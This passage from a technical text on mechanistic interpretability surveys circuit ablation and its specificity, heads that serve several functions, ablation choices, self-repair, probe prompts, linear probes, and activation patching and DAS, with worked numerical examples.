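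Drops on different tasks are hard to compare directly. Accuracy on a yes-or-no task falls only to about 50% when the model guesses, while accuracy at addition can fall to zero. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) avoid this problem by holding the task fixed and changing which circuit they remove. If Δ(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after they ablate the circuit for task B, the specificity gap of task A is

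gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − the average of Δ(A, B) over all the other tasks B.

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating another task's circuit lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points and the addition circuit is barely specific to addition. If ablating another task's circuit lowers the score by only 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points and the addition circuit is much more specific.

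### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

For each task, Li and Subramani scored the model's units on 1,000 examples, once with EAP-IG and once with RelP. They took the top 10% of units on each example as that example's circuit, and the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits as the task's circuit. They then set the task circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They did this at the component level (attention heads and whole MLP blocks, 234 to 1,188 per model) and at the neuron level (individual MLP neurons, 229,376 to 350,208 per model).

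They also measured reuse, the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over examples. If 15 of the 20 units in an example's circuit are also in the task's circuit, the share for that example is 75%. In the table, "extra damage" is the accuracy the model lost beyond what it lost with the random set, as a share of its original accuracy.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Extra damage | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, average ablation |
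|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Component-level circuits were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. Even RelP's gap of 5.4 points between the two came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron-level circuits were much more specific, but the neurons that mattered for one example mostly didn't matter for the next.

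The component-level circuits were unspecific because they shared many components. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

The size of the circuits may explain part of the near-zero gap. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuit for addition contained 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing nearly all the MLP blocks may leave the model with little accuracy on any task, so the gap would be close to zero whatever the blocks do. It was also impossible to pick a random set of 24 MLP blocks outside the circuit for comparison, because only two remained.

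Smaller sets of components are sometimes specific to one task. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. They also took the components that appeared in every example's circuit. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components shared by both from those unique to one. Removing the components unique to addition reduced the models' accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the shared components reduced accuracy the most, and removing the unique ones reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Heads and MLP blocks can therefore be specific to a task, but most of those that EAP-IG ranks highly are not.

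### Learned features and the exception of IOI

Smaller units might give circuits that are both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B with learned features from existing sparse autoencoders, about 16,000 features for each of the 26 layers. The gap, measured here as a share of the original accuracy, was 28.3% for learned features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17.3% for learned features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that improvement came from addition. Reuse for components was at least 91% on every task.

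The circuits of learned features averaged 226 units, about a tenth of the neuron circuits' 2,242, which makes them easier to study. But learned features didn't remove the trade-off between consistency and specificity, at least in this one model. An autoencoder also rebuilds activations imperfectly, and Li and Subramani held the error fixed so that the model would otherwise behave normally. Any features the autoencoder had missed therefore stayed in place during the ablation. At layer 22, the error contained 53% of the variation in the activations.

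IOI was an exception at the finer levels. Ablating the 256 learned features that the IOI examples had in common left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani ablated each example's own top 10%, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the correct name differ between examples. This is plausible, since the names vary within a fixed template, but the second ablation also covered far more features, over a thousand per example. If they are right, selecting the units that recur across examples can discard the features that determine the answer.

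### Why tasks share components

Two tasks may share a component because the model solves both with the same procedure. The best-known case for this is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compares IOI with a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) are in both.

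The shared heads had similar roles on the two tasks. Early heads detected a repeated word (a name in IOI, an object in the colour task), and late heads copied the answer. The tasks differed mainly in the heads between these two groups. In IOI, inhibition heads (the counterparts of the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small) directed the copying heads away from the repeated name, whereas in the colour task other heads directed them towards the right object.

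GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that activating the missing steps of the IOI procedure would help. They forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours. A negative mover head lowers the logits of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The copying heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the account of IOI predicted.

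This intervention is better evidence than the 78% overlap because it tested a prediction about what the inhibition heads do. However, the researchers had to specify for the heads which colours were wrong. The result shows these heads can steer the copying heads on a new task, but not that the unmodified model uses them this way. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads normally worked slightly against the right answer on the colour task.

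Li and Subramani object that overlap between circuits doesn't show whether tasks share a procedure or only use parts that every task needs. In their experiments, even the circuits for addition and science questions shared most of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits had 17 components in common. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, half of all those in the model. Li and Subramani did not investigate what these blocks do.

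The other three were attention heads. L4H10 gave about 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, and heads that do this are often inactive. L15H18 gave 74% to the body of the prompt and concentrated on the words that mattered for the task, such as digits in addition and names in IOI. L9H21 split its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and often attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. All three roles look general, but Li and Subramani examined only 16 prompts per task, and a head's attention pattern doesn't establish what information it passes on.

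The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads when they compared the two tasks, whereas most of the shared parts in Llama were MLP blocks. They also checked two less similar tasks, and found that the circuit for Greater-Than shared 17% of its components with the IOI circuit and 22% with the colour circuit, while the circuit for naming capital cities shared 25% with both. So tasks in GPT-2 Medium did not always share a high proportion of attention heads. The high overlap between IOI and the colour task may not hold in larger models. Among the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads had the same function on both tasks.

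A third possibility is that the component has a different function in each task. Ablating it on a wider range of tasks can distinguish between only some of these possibilities.

| Why two tasks need the component | Effect of ablation on similar tasks | Effect on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| They use the same procedure | Harm | Little harm |
| It is general machinery | Harm | Harm |
| It does a different job in each | Harm | Harm wherever it has a job |

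If removing a component harms only tasks that involve copying from a list, this suggests that those tasks share a procedure involving it. If removing it harms every task, the component could do something that all of them need, or it could do many separate jobs.

### One head with several jobs

Kadem and Zheng cite head 1.4 in a four-layer transformer without MLPs as an example of a component that does different jobs in different contexts. Researchers studying how this model completes Python documentation noticed that the head did two different things within one prompt. They then examined about 5 million of its attention patterns, from 5,000 samples of web text and code, and wrote prompts for three of its behaviours.

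At one position in the prompt, the ablation made the head attend only to the start of the text. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct.

| Behaviour | What the head attends to | Head intact | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | The token after an earlier copy of the current one | 93% | 25% |
| Indentation | An earlier line break with deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
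| Previous token | The token just before | 100% | 80% |

On the previous-token prompts, accuracy fell by only 20 percentage points, but the average probability of the correct token fell from 0.87 to 0.40. The head therefore mattered for all three behaviours. The accuracy figures alone would also fit a head that did one general job in all three, but the researchers knew the jobs differed because they looked at where the head attended. Many of the patterns fitted none of their categories, so the head probably has more jobs than these three.

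Larger models have similar heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the length of a line of text. For that task, the head attends from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the parts of a long word. The head's activations formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which makes it unlikely that they are all the same behaviour. Even the label "years" was incomplete, because in a fixed prompt the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

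Another head in the same model led to the opposite conclusion. Earlier work had found that it selects the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. On a broad range of text, it seemed to find whatever earlier content the model was about to repeat, and multiple-choice answers were one case of this. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they aren't fully convinced, because they looked at few examples and don't have a precise description of that function to test.

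Ablating a head could harm several tasks whether the head does one job that they all rely on or several unrelated jobs, so researchers need other evidence to tell which is true. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* adds that a single computation may be spread over several heads. These cases are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody knows the true features and computations in advance.

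### When two ablations disagree

The value used to replace a component's output can also change which component appears to matter. In May 2026, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. To find out which head in the layer produces the feature, the researcher ablated the heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences containing a repeated token and measured how much the feature's activation changed.

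| Head in layer 12 | Set to zero | Set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 seems to be the main source of the feature. With average ablation, no head seems to be a source, and head 2 has the largest effect, in the wrong direction for a source. The researcher had half-drafted an account of head 3 as the source before trying average ablation.

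One explanation is that head 3 never outputs zero in normal use, so setting it to zero puts the model in an unfamiliar state. But average ablation can also mislead, because it misses signals that are nearly constant, as in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities. The researcher averaged head 3's output over the same sequences, which all contained a repetition, so the average may still signal repetition. Averaging over sequences without repetition would be a better test.

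The two methods did agree about a different feature, which responds to repeated phrasing. It fell by about 30% under both when the researcher ablated head 6, so the link between head 6 and this feature is more credible. All these figures come from one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run.

Li and Subramani found much less disagreement for whole circuits. When they repeated their experiments with average activations, the component-level drops in accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with those from zero ablation. Checking results with a second type of ablation seems more important for claims about what one head contributes to one feature than for claims about a large set of components.

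In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a way to compare the methods by treating each replacement value as a dose of a component's signal. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false. A dose of +1 is the component's normal activation on a statement, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The halfway point is 4, and each unit of distance from it is one unit of dose. Setting the neuron to 4 on the true statement removes the signal, for a dose of 0. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −4, because 0 is four units from the halfway point on the "false" side. On the false statement, setting it to 0 gives a dose of +4, which exaggerates the normal signal instead of removing it. Average ablation comes close to a dose of 0 when the two kinds of statement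 are balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 on pairs whose activations are nearly equal.

### Compensation for a removed part

Later parts of a model can make up for some of the damage from an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures it for a single head as

change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair.

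If a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5, self-repair by later components has made up the other 1.5. Ablation then understates the head's direct effect by a factor of four. If the head adds 2 on each of two tasks but later components compensate on only one, ablation could also make the head wrongly look specific to the other task.

The standard example is the IOI circuit's backup heads, which seem inactive until researchers remove the Name Movers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components are already active in the intact model, where they counteract the earlier component's signal. When that signal disappears, they stop counteracting it.

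To test this, they had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to several doses and measured how much each later unit supported the right answer. For most units, the result was close to a straight line between doses of +1 and −1:

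support = own + γ × dose.

Here "own" is the unit's support at a dose of zero, and γ (gamma) is how strongly its support depends on the earlier signal. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −2 has a support of −1 at the normal dose of +1, so it works against the right answer. At a dose of 0, its support is +1. An ordinary ablation would make this unit look like a backup that had switched on, though it followed the same rule at both doses.

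Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a clear slope, which was negative for 52 of them, as in the example. Lines fitted to responses at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, which is evidence against a sudden switch. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable IOI heads also followed the rule, all with negative slopes. However, the main experiments used a single kind of task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so the share that compensates could be quite different for other tasks and units.

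Other evidence suggests that compensation isn't only a response to ablation. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), layers partly correct earlier layers several times on nearly every token of ordinary text. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less and less until they had almost stopped, while backup heads contributed more.

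The backup heads in that experiment apparently respond to changes that reach them through other parts of the model. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads, those backup heads did not increase their contribution. This result doesn't fit the simplest version of the account, in which a later unit reacts directly to the missing signal. A head that becomes more active after an ablation may therefore be reacting to something other than the feature the removed head supplied.

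### Why more tasks do not name the feature

Testing more tasks seems as if it should eventually identify the feature, since each task adds a measurement. But in the earlier formula for a component with two features, the direction w along which later parts read the output can change from task to task. On task t, setting the component's output to zero removes

effect(t) = aₜ(wₜ · u) + bₜ(wₜ · v).

Even if the experimenter can measure aₜ and bₜ, the amounts of the two features, each task adds one measurement and two unknowns, wₜ · u and wₜ · v, so six tasks give six measurements and twelve unknowns.

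Ablating a component on several tasks can show that it serves many of them, but not which feature it uses in each. Two tasks with different mixtures of the features would be enough to identify the feature if later parts of the model read the component in the same way on every task. However, a component can send different information to different later parts, and the tasks may rely on different parts. To identify the feature, the experimenter has to keep the task the same and vary one feature at a time.

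## Probe prompts and probing classifiers

To vary one feature at a time, an experimenter needs probe prompts that separate features usually found together. For example, a neuron that is active on French text and inactive on English text may respond to French itself or to accented letters, which are common in French and rare in English.

### A two-by-two design

The experimenter can separate the two by writing four kinds of sentence:

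- French with accents: "Le café est fermé"
- French without accents: "Le chat dort sur le lit"
- English with accents: "Zoë Muñoz flew to São Paulo"
- English without accents: "The cat sleeps on the bed"

The table gives illustrative activations for five kinds of neuron.

| Sentences | Responds to French | Responds to accents | Adds up both | Responds to either | Needs both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
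| French with accents | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| French without accents | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| English with accents | 0 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| English without accents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five neurons differ only in the two middle rows. The first and last rows are the same for all five, so testing on more typical French and English text would not tell the neurons apart.

Averages over the rows can hide how a neuron combines the two features. The effect of French is the average of the two French rows minus the average of the two English rows. For the neuron that adds up both features, this is 6.5 − 1.5 = 5, and the same calculation for accents gives 3. For each of the last two neurons, both effects are 4, although one neuron responds to either feature and the other responds only when both are present. To distinguish them, the experimenter subtracts the effect of accents in English from their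 effect in French. The result is −8 for the neuron that responds to either feature, 8 for the one that requires both, and 0 for the one that adds them up. If the experimenter already knew that the effects add, one new contrast would be enough.

The English sentences shouldn't get their accents from words like "café", because those words are also French and could activate a neuron that detects French. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect French but also fired on French names in other languages. It is better to find French sentences that have no accents than to delete the accents, since deleting them produces misspellings that the model may split into different tokens.

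Another option is to keep the word the same and change its surroundings. Gurnee and colleagues compared each token's activations across contexts and found a neuron that responds to "return" in Go but not in other programming languages.

Activations show what a neuron responds to, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, the experimenter can ablate the neuron on all four kinds of sentence and fill in the same table with the effects. Gurnee and colleagues did a simpler version, ablating a French neuron on text in several languages. Prediction error on French rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, and error on other languages barely changed.

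### Language or spelling, reasoning or cue words

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* and found that spelling mattered a great deal. They rewrote Hindi sentences in the Latin alphabet, once with accents and similar marks and once without, and looked for neurons and learned features that were active mainly on one language. The original and the two Latin versions activated largely different sets. Across languages, the sets for native and Latin spelling typically overlapped by less than 0.3 (shared units divided by all units in either set). Shuffling the words within each sentence usually changed the sets much less.

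Most of these "language" units therefore seem to depend on how the text is written. Larger models could translate the Latin versions fairly well, so an inability to read them doesn't fully explain this. The overlap may understate what the versions share, because Verma and colleagues selected the units separately for each version. A unit just below the cut-off for one version would count as absent.

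Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied similar logic to features that seem to detect reasoning. Reasoning text contains many cue words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that is more active on it may be detecting only those words. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 learned features that best separated reasoning from other text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate it into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, including those that responded only weakly.

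This fills only one of the two missing cells. It shows that the words are enough to activate a feature, not that reasoning adds nothing. For 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had a language model fill both cells. The model wrote text with the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning to remove the pattern. None of the 248 passed. The standard was strict, because the search could stop after three counterexamples of each kind, however rare such text is in practice. The result rules out a clean "reasoning" label for these features, but some could still respond partly to reasoning.

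### Automating probe prompts

Writing prompts for each component by hand is slow. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates this for attribution graphs, which show how the learned features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the answer. A graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features, and interpreting a graph by hand reportedly takes an experienced researcher about two hours. The automated pipeline takes 14 to 24 minutes on one graphics processor, including producing the graph.

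The pipeline starts with a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model lists its main concepts and writes four or five new prompts with similar wording, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The pipeline runs every feature on every prompt and records where the feature is most active and how concentrated its activity is. It then applies fixed rules to these measurements to assign the feature one of four roles.

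| Role | Pattern across prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word detector | Peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of prompts | "iPhone" |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | "Edward", "Hopper" and the title of Hopper's painting *Nighthawks* |
| Relationship | Is active across much of the prompt, with no clear peak | Words about states and their capitals |
| Output promoter | Peaks in later layers on words like "is" or "the", near a content word | The "is" before a founder's name |

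Features with the same role and name form a group. On the Dallas prompt alone, one feature looks like a detector for the word "is". On the new prompts, it responds most strongly to "the" just before "capital", so the pipeline labels it as promoting the output "capital". The label is imperfect because the feature also responds moderately to the "is" before "Austin".

Birardi released the first version of the method in November 2025, before testing the groups with interventions. In the later version, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state, book, product or painting, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model gave the answer for the second.

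| Answer the model has to give | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| State capital | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painter's first name | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random features matched the labelled ones in number and layer, so the labels capture something the model uses. But the labelled results are the best for each pair from seven combinations of groups and a range of strengths. With all three groups and the default strength, the rate for state capitals was only 31.5%.

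Of 49 swaps with Texas as the target, 40 succeeded with the pipeline's groups and 38 with groups made by people. This comparison is limited because human labels existed only for the Texas graph, so the pipeline supplied the other state's groups in both cases.

The prompts also do little to separate features that occur together. The only state named in the Dallas prompts is Texas, so a feature that detects the name of any American state could get the label "Texas". A prompt with the same wording about Oklahoma would reveal the mistake. Birardi and Paulo say that such near-miss prompts, which differ only slightly from the original in something the model might confuse, should separate features considerably better. The rules also rely on a list of 87 English function words, and the pipeline failed on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French function words.

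Birardi and Paulo note that a learned feature may have several meanings overall but one clear role within a family of prompts. That narrower role is what matters when studying a circuit.

### Probing classifiers

A common kind of probing classifier is the linear probe. For "French", it calculates

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the activation, w and b are learned weights and a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The experimenter trains the probe on some labelled examples and tests it on others.

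An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, so it may show that a layer contains the property without showing where. Sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues developed in 2023, limits the probe to k neurons. They tested over 100 features in seven models. With k = 1, the method finds the neuron that best predicts a feature. A larger k can reveal features spread over several neurons. For example, they found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three neurons' activations separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly.

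The probe's errors can help refine a label. Suppose a sample contains 300 French words, and a neuron fires on 100 words, of which 90 are French. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 30% (90 of 300). This high precision and low recall suggest a feature narrower than French, perhaps French nouns. Low precision with high recall would suggest a broader feature, or a neuron that responds to several unrelated features.

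A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. If an activation contains x₁ and x₂ separately, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn to compute x₁ XOR x₂ even if the model never does. A probe for grammar may memorise that "cat" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives each word a random label. If a probe scores 95% on nouns and verbs, and the same kind of probe scores 90% on the random labels, memorising words could explain most of the first probe's success. A control score of 55% would make memorisation a much weaker explanation.

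A simpler control shuffles the labels between examples. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) combines this with matched pairs of prompts, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A. It keeps both prompts of a pair in the same split, training or test, so the probe can't succeed on a test question by having seen its reverse in training.

These controls do not catch everything that correlates with the property in the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe that appears to detect a word's grammatical role may instead detect how common the word is. The remedy is again to find examples in which the two vary independently, such as rare and common words of each part of speech.

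### Information that is present but unused

The main objection to probes is that an activation can contain information that the rest of the model does not use. This happens in the earlier formula for a component with two features when w · v is zero.

Elazar and colleagues responded with *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removes the property and measures whether behaviour changes. If the probe reads the property along a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

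a′ = a − (v · a)v.

Removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the model's predictions stay the same after the removal, they probably did not depend on the information in that direction. Elazar and colleagues removed directions from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and found that a high probe score for a property did not mean that the model used the property to predict words.

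Removing one feature can also damage others with similar directions. Suppose an activation (5, 0) contains only feature A, along the direction (1, 0). The experimenter projects out the direction of feature B, (0.8, 0.6). The activation becomes (1.8, −2.4), and the reading for A falls from 5 to 1.8. Any change in behaviour could then come from weakening A.

### Testing probes against causal effects

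Several studies from 2026 compared what probes can read with what affects the output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on six Pythia models at eight stages of training. From step 1,000 of 143,000 onward, the probes could read the target property almost perfectly. But adding the probe's direction to the activation had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. It made the answer worse in four and better in one.

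This doesn't show that the models ignored the property, because a probe can find the wrong direction for a property that the model does use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way this happens. For each of the main directions in which activations vary, the weight in a linear regression probe is

weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

The covariance measures how closely the activation along that direction follows the property, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. Suppose a direction that the model uses has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, so an ordinary probe gives it a weight of 0.25. An unused direction has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.0001, so its weight is 1, four times as large. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.0001, so the direction the model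 uses has by far the larger weight.

Emneby and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict people's birth years. They then copied the activation along the probe's direction from a prompt about one person into a prompt about another, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the first person's. For comparison, they trained a direction on the results of such interventions.

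| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both columns give mean squared errors, but on different scales. The probe that predicted birth year best had no causal effect, since its intervention error of 13.7 is the same as the error with no intervention. The probe with a penalty pointed within about 26 degrees of the direction trained on interventions, although it was trained only to predict birth years. However, Emneby and colleagues did use interventions to choose the size of the penalty, and they recommend that others do so.

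Testing on new examples would have revealed the problem with the ordinary probe in Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same test would not have revealed it in a small transformer, where the ordinary probe predicted new examples about ten times better than the probe with a penalty, even though intervening along the ordinary probe's direction did almost nothing.

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the learned features closest to that direction may not be responsible. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to lie. Removing the whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 learned features most closely aligned with it changed the answer on only about 6%, compared with less than 1% for random features.

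Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature contributes its activation multiplied by its alignment, so a perfectly aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little. Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using both quantities, and removing those features changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. The probe was a useful guide once they took activations into account, at least in one layer of one model.

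The two kinds of evidence also agree more closely in some models than in others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that probes could read hierarchical relations between concepts in all four models it tested. The probes' directions had a fairly strong influence on word predictions in two Llama models, but often only a weak one in Qwen3 14B.

### Screening many components

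Probes can still narrow the list of candidate features with little compute, because the experimenter can reuse one set of activations for every new probe. Testing three candidates in all 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small takes 468 probes but no further runs of the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check with causal interventions or other methods.

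Probes and probe prompts cannot reveal a feature that nobody included as a candidate. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, but more than half of its activations were on section headings. Headings were too rare to affect the score because the comparison text was a random sample of everything else in the papers. Similarly, most of the neurons that seemed to detect athletes responded to anything about a particular sport, and the one for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

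## Steering and swapping features

Probe prompts vary a feature in the text. Researchers can also vary it inside the model, either by swapping in its value from another input or by steering. Both methods test what the feature does, but they can also put the model in a state that no input would produce.

### Where the position signal comes from

The experiment on names and positions, in which Wang and colleagues patched the four S-Inhibition Heads, is an example of swapping. The formula they fitted to its six results is

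logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

In the formula, position is 1 if the patch keeps the original position and −1 if it inverts it. Name is 1 if the patch keeps the original name, 0 if it uses a random one and −1 if it exchanges the two names. With the original name and an inverted position, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The average error was about 7% of the unpatched logit difference.

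All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts. Adding 0.28 to each prediction would reduce the average error from about 0.28 to 0.10, so a small part of the preference for the right name seems to depend on neither signal.

The S-Inhibition Heads attend mainly to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from earlier heads. Wang and colleagues suspected the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads and repeated the experiment on them. Patching in their output from sentences with a different position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Using sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. So these earlier heads supply the position and hardly any information about the name. That information probably reaches the S-Inhibition Heads by another route.

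This design depends on sentences that separate the two features. Because it swaps the heads' whole output, it can't show where in the activation each feature lies.

### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention, another name for activation patching, can also swap a single direction. Let b be the activation on the input being tested, a the activation on a second input, and v a direction of length 1. The new activation is

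b′ = b + (v · a − v · b)v.

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), b be (0, 10) and a be (5, 0). The reading along v is 8 for b and 3 for a, so the swap subtracts 5v from b and gives (−3, 6). The reading along v is now 3, as in a, and the reading at right angles to v is unchanged.

To judge whether a swap worked, researchers write a simple procedure the model might follow, such as "find the position of the repeated name, then give the other name". The procedure predicts the answer for each swap, and the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), the study of tiny networks by Méloux and colleagues, points out that this measure assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the activation, which may not be true of real networks.

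Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction to swap. It uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the new coordinates gives the predicted answer as often as possible. The researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that also learns this number.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to look for the position signal in GPT-2 small's residual stream just after layer 8, between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers. The training pairs differed only in the order of the first two names, and the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Swapping one direction out of 768 made the model give the wrong name 74.8% of the time, compared with 54.8% for swapping the whole residual stream at that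 token. DAS had therefore found a direction with a stronger effect than the natural difference between the two sentences.

The researchers also had evidence that did not come from DAS. They calculated the direction the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive to, and its cosine with the DAS direction was 0.78 (two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03). They also found that the S-Inhibition Heads write to the DAS direction, so they knew which components supply the signal and which use it.

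In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran the same search at more places in the model. Accuracy was about 11% on the input to layer 8, 48% on the output of its attention heads and 69% on the output of the whole layer, so the heads add much of the signal.

When Wu and colleagues searched each of the layer's heads separately, every head had 0% accuracy. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, the two S-Inhibition Heads in this layer, reached less than 20% together. Wu and colleagues conclude that the position signal is spread over many heads. However, accuracy counts only swaps that change the answer. In Wang and colleagues' formula, inverting the position in all four S-Inhibition Heads lowers the logit difference by 2 × 2.31 = 4.62. If each head contributed a quarter of this, swapping one would lower the logit difference from about 3.6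 to 2.4, and the model would still give the right name. A head can therefore carry the position and still score 0%. We still don't know whether each S-Inhibition Head carries both the name and the position.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

A swap that produces the predicted answer may also change things it shouldn't. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests for this with facts about entities such as cities. Suppose a researcher swaps Tokyo's country into the activation for Paris. To do well, the method must make the model place Paris in Japan, but the model must still place Paris in Europe and give French as its language.

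The second requirement is slightly unnatural because a model may work out a city's continent from its country. If it does, a perfect swap of the country would also change the continent, which the test would count as a failure. A score below 100% therefore doesn't always mean the method found the wrong direction.

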